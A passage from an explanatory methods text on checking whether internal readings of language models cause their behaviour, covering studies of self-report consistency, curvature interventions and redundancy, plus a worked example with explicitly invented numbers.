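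Another study added a kind of sham to medical prompts by changing details that should not affect the recommendation, such as the patient's name. It also changed details that should, such as cholesterol. The share of the first kind of change that the test detects is its false-positive rate, and the share of the second kind is its true-positive rate.

The method detects only changes that appear in the similarity scores, so a null result doesn't mean the two sets of replies have identical distributions. Like other distance measures, ω doesn't measure the direction of the change.

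### When one conversation drives both readings

Two readings can each respond reliably and still agree only because the same context affects both. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, tested this with self-reports instead of an internal reading. They gave 11 models a questionnaire about a specific behaviour and then a task that measured it. The tasks were a card game for risk-taking, group pressure for sycophancy, a test of confidence for honesty, and word associations for implicit bias.

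In one version, the questionnaire and the task were part of the same conversation. In the other, the task began in a new conversation with the same temperature, random seed and system prompt. The researchers correlated answers with behaviour across about 54 combinations of settings for each model, then averaged the correlations over models. The last column shows how well behaviour in one version predicted behaviour in the other.

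| Task | Same session | Separate sessions | Consistency of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

For sycophancy, the agreement disappeared. The models' questionnaire answers were still fairly consistent between versions (0.59), but their behaviour was not, which suggests that the questionnaire had influenced their behaviour when it was in the context. Across all tasks, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clear positive correlation in separate sessions. Two of the other nine models, Phi-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had no positive correlation to begin with.

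Priming by the questionnaire doesn't explain everything. If it did, removing the priming should leave sycophantic behaviour in the two versions roughly unrelated, but in Qwen 235B the two were almost perfectly negatively correlated (−0.96).

Separate sessions don't remove every common cause either. The system prompt or temperature could affect both the answers about honesty and the behaviour. Kocielnik and colleagues calculated each correlation within one model, so training was the same under all 54 combinations of settings. They attribute the surviving correlations to a shared origin in training, but something in the settings must also be changing both the answers and the behaviour.

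For probes, the equivalent control is to take the internal reading in a copy of the conversation without the rating question, since the question can shift the reading. These controls don't help when the dose is the common cause of the internal reading and the rating, because it has to be present for both. The researcher then has to hold the dose fixed and change the internal state directly.

### Changes of matched size

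King, Fedorenko and Hosseini (2026), in *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, intervened on how sharply a model's activations turn from one token to the next. For example, if the activations at three successive tokens are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), the path turns by 90°. If the last one were (2, 0), the path would be straight. Their internal measure, contextual curvature, is the average of three successive turns.

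The behavioural measure was the entropy of the next-token prediction, which measures uncertainty. It is 1 bit when the probability is split evenly between two tokens and 2 bits when it is split evenly among four. In the middle layers of GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, sharper turns were only weakly correlated with higher entropy (r of about 0.15 at most).

King and colleagues then pushed single activations by 20% of the distance to the next token's activation. They used five kinds of push:

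- in any direction
- within a random plane
- within the plane in which activations generally vary most
- within the plane in which the passage's own steps vary most
- within the plane of the two latest steps

For each token, they made 300 pushes of each kind and correlated the change in curvature with the change in entropy.

Pushes of equal length don't change the curvature equally. In GPT-2 XL's 1,600 dimensions, a random push lies almost entirely outside the plane of the turn, so a weak correlation might only mean that the curvature had barely moved. To correct for this, the researchers sorted the changes in curvature into 100 bins by size and weighted each push:

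weight = (share of reference pushes in the bin) / (share of this kind of push in the bin)

The pushes in any direction served as the reference. If a bin holds 20% of the reference pushes but only 5% of the pushes in the plane of the two latest steps, each push in that 5% counts four times. After this matching, curvature was reliably linked to entropy only for the two kinds of push that followed the passage's own path, and the link was strongest for pushes in the plane of the two latest steps.

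A difference in the size of the curvature change is therefore an unlikely explanation. However, the researchers capped the weights at 10, so the matching is only approximate where the two kinds of push overlap little. Pushes along the path may also change something besides curvature, such as how far the activation has advanced. In Pythia's late layers, the link reversed and the pushes scrambled the ranking of possible next tokens. The ranking stayed mostly intact in the middle layers, so general damage is a less likely explanation for the main result.

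The researchers also trained small models with a penalty on curvature. These models became slightly more certain on three datasets, while models trained with the opposite penalty became less certain on two of the three. The correlations and the training results both suggest that curvature influences uncertainty, but neither measures how much uncertainty changes for a given change in curvature.

A failed intervention is harder to interpret. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), a probe could read how settled an agent's choice of action was, but steering at the same place changed the action no more than steering in a random direction did. The study had no positive control (a direction known to change this model's actions), so the steering method itself may have failed. *Representation Without Control* (2026) leaves open whether its null result applies only to one layer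 and token position.

Redundancy can also hide a cause. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example in which components A and B both copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. Setting A to 0 never changes the output, because B still carries the input, so a researcher who only removes components would miss A's effect. Setting A to 1 when the input is 0 does change the output, from 0 to 1.

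### A worked test

The numbers in this example are invented. In the prompt, the user has taken a painkiller, and the dose doubles at each step from 500 mg to 8,000 mg. The internal reading is the projection onto a fear direction. The behavioural reading is the log-odds that the reply tells the user to seek urgent help. The sham uses the same five numbers in a sentence about steps walked.

The researcher chooses the layer, doses and readings in advance and averages each value over 50 wordings not used to find the fear direction. Repeating an average with other new wordings changes it by about 0.1, which is the noise floor.

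| Doublings | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear reading | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 0.50 |
| Log-odds of urgent advice | −2.0 | −1.3 | −0.4 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.80 |
| Fear reading, sham | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.02 |
| Log-odds, sham | −5.0 | −5.1 | −5.0 | −4.9 | −5.0 | 0.02 |

The gain is the slope of the best-fitting line. For these five doses, it is the sum of (dose − 2) × reading, divided by 10. For the fear reading, that gives

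(−2 × 1.0 − 1 × 1.5 + 0 × 2.1 + 1 × 2.5 + 2 × 3.0) / 10 = 0.50

Both painkiller curves stay within about 0.1 of their lines, so the responses are proportional to the number of doublings as far as this test can show. The sham gains are close to zero, so larger numbers alone don't explain the rise. The researcher also projects the activations onto 99 random directions of the same length as the fear direction. Their gains range from −0.21 to 0.19, all below the fear direction's 0.50, so p = 1/100.

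The amount may raise fear, which may in turn make the advice more urgent. If so, each unit of fear should add 0.80/0.50 = 1.6 to the log-odds. To test this, the researcher runs a control that keeps the amount at 500 mg and adds just enough of the fear direction to reproduce the five readings.

| Fear reading set to | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds expected if fear drives the advice | −2.0 | −1.2 | −0.2 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
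| Log-odds measured | −2.0 | −2.0 | −1.9 | −1.9 | −1.9 |

The measured gain is about 0.06 per unit of fear. Adding the 99 random directions at the same strengths gives gains from −0.12 to 0.14, and 31 of them are at least 0.06, so p = 32/100. The first conclusion no longer holds. Increasing the amount raises the fear reading and makes the advice more urgent, but almost none of the added urgency comes through fear. This test could miss an effect of up to about 0.14, which is less than a tenth of the expected 1.6.

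The researcher still has to add a direction already known to change the advice, to show that the intervention works. Fear might also matter only when the prompt contains a dangerous amount. To check, the researcher can hold the fear reading at 1.0 on the 8,000 mg prompt. If the log-odds stay near 1.1, the advice doesn't depend on the fear reading for that prompt either.
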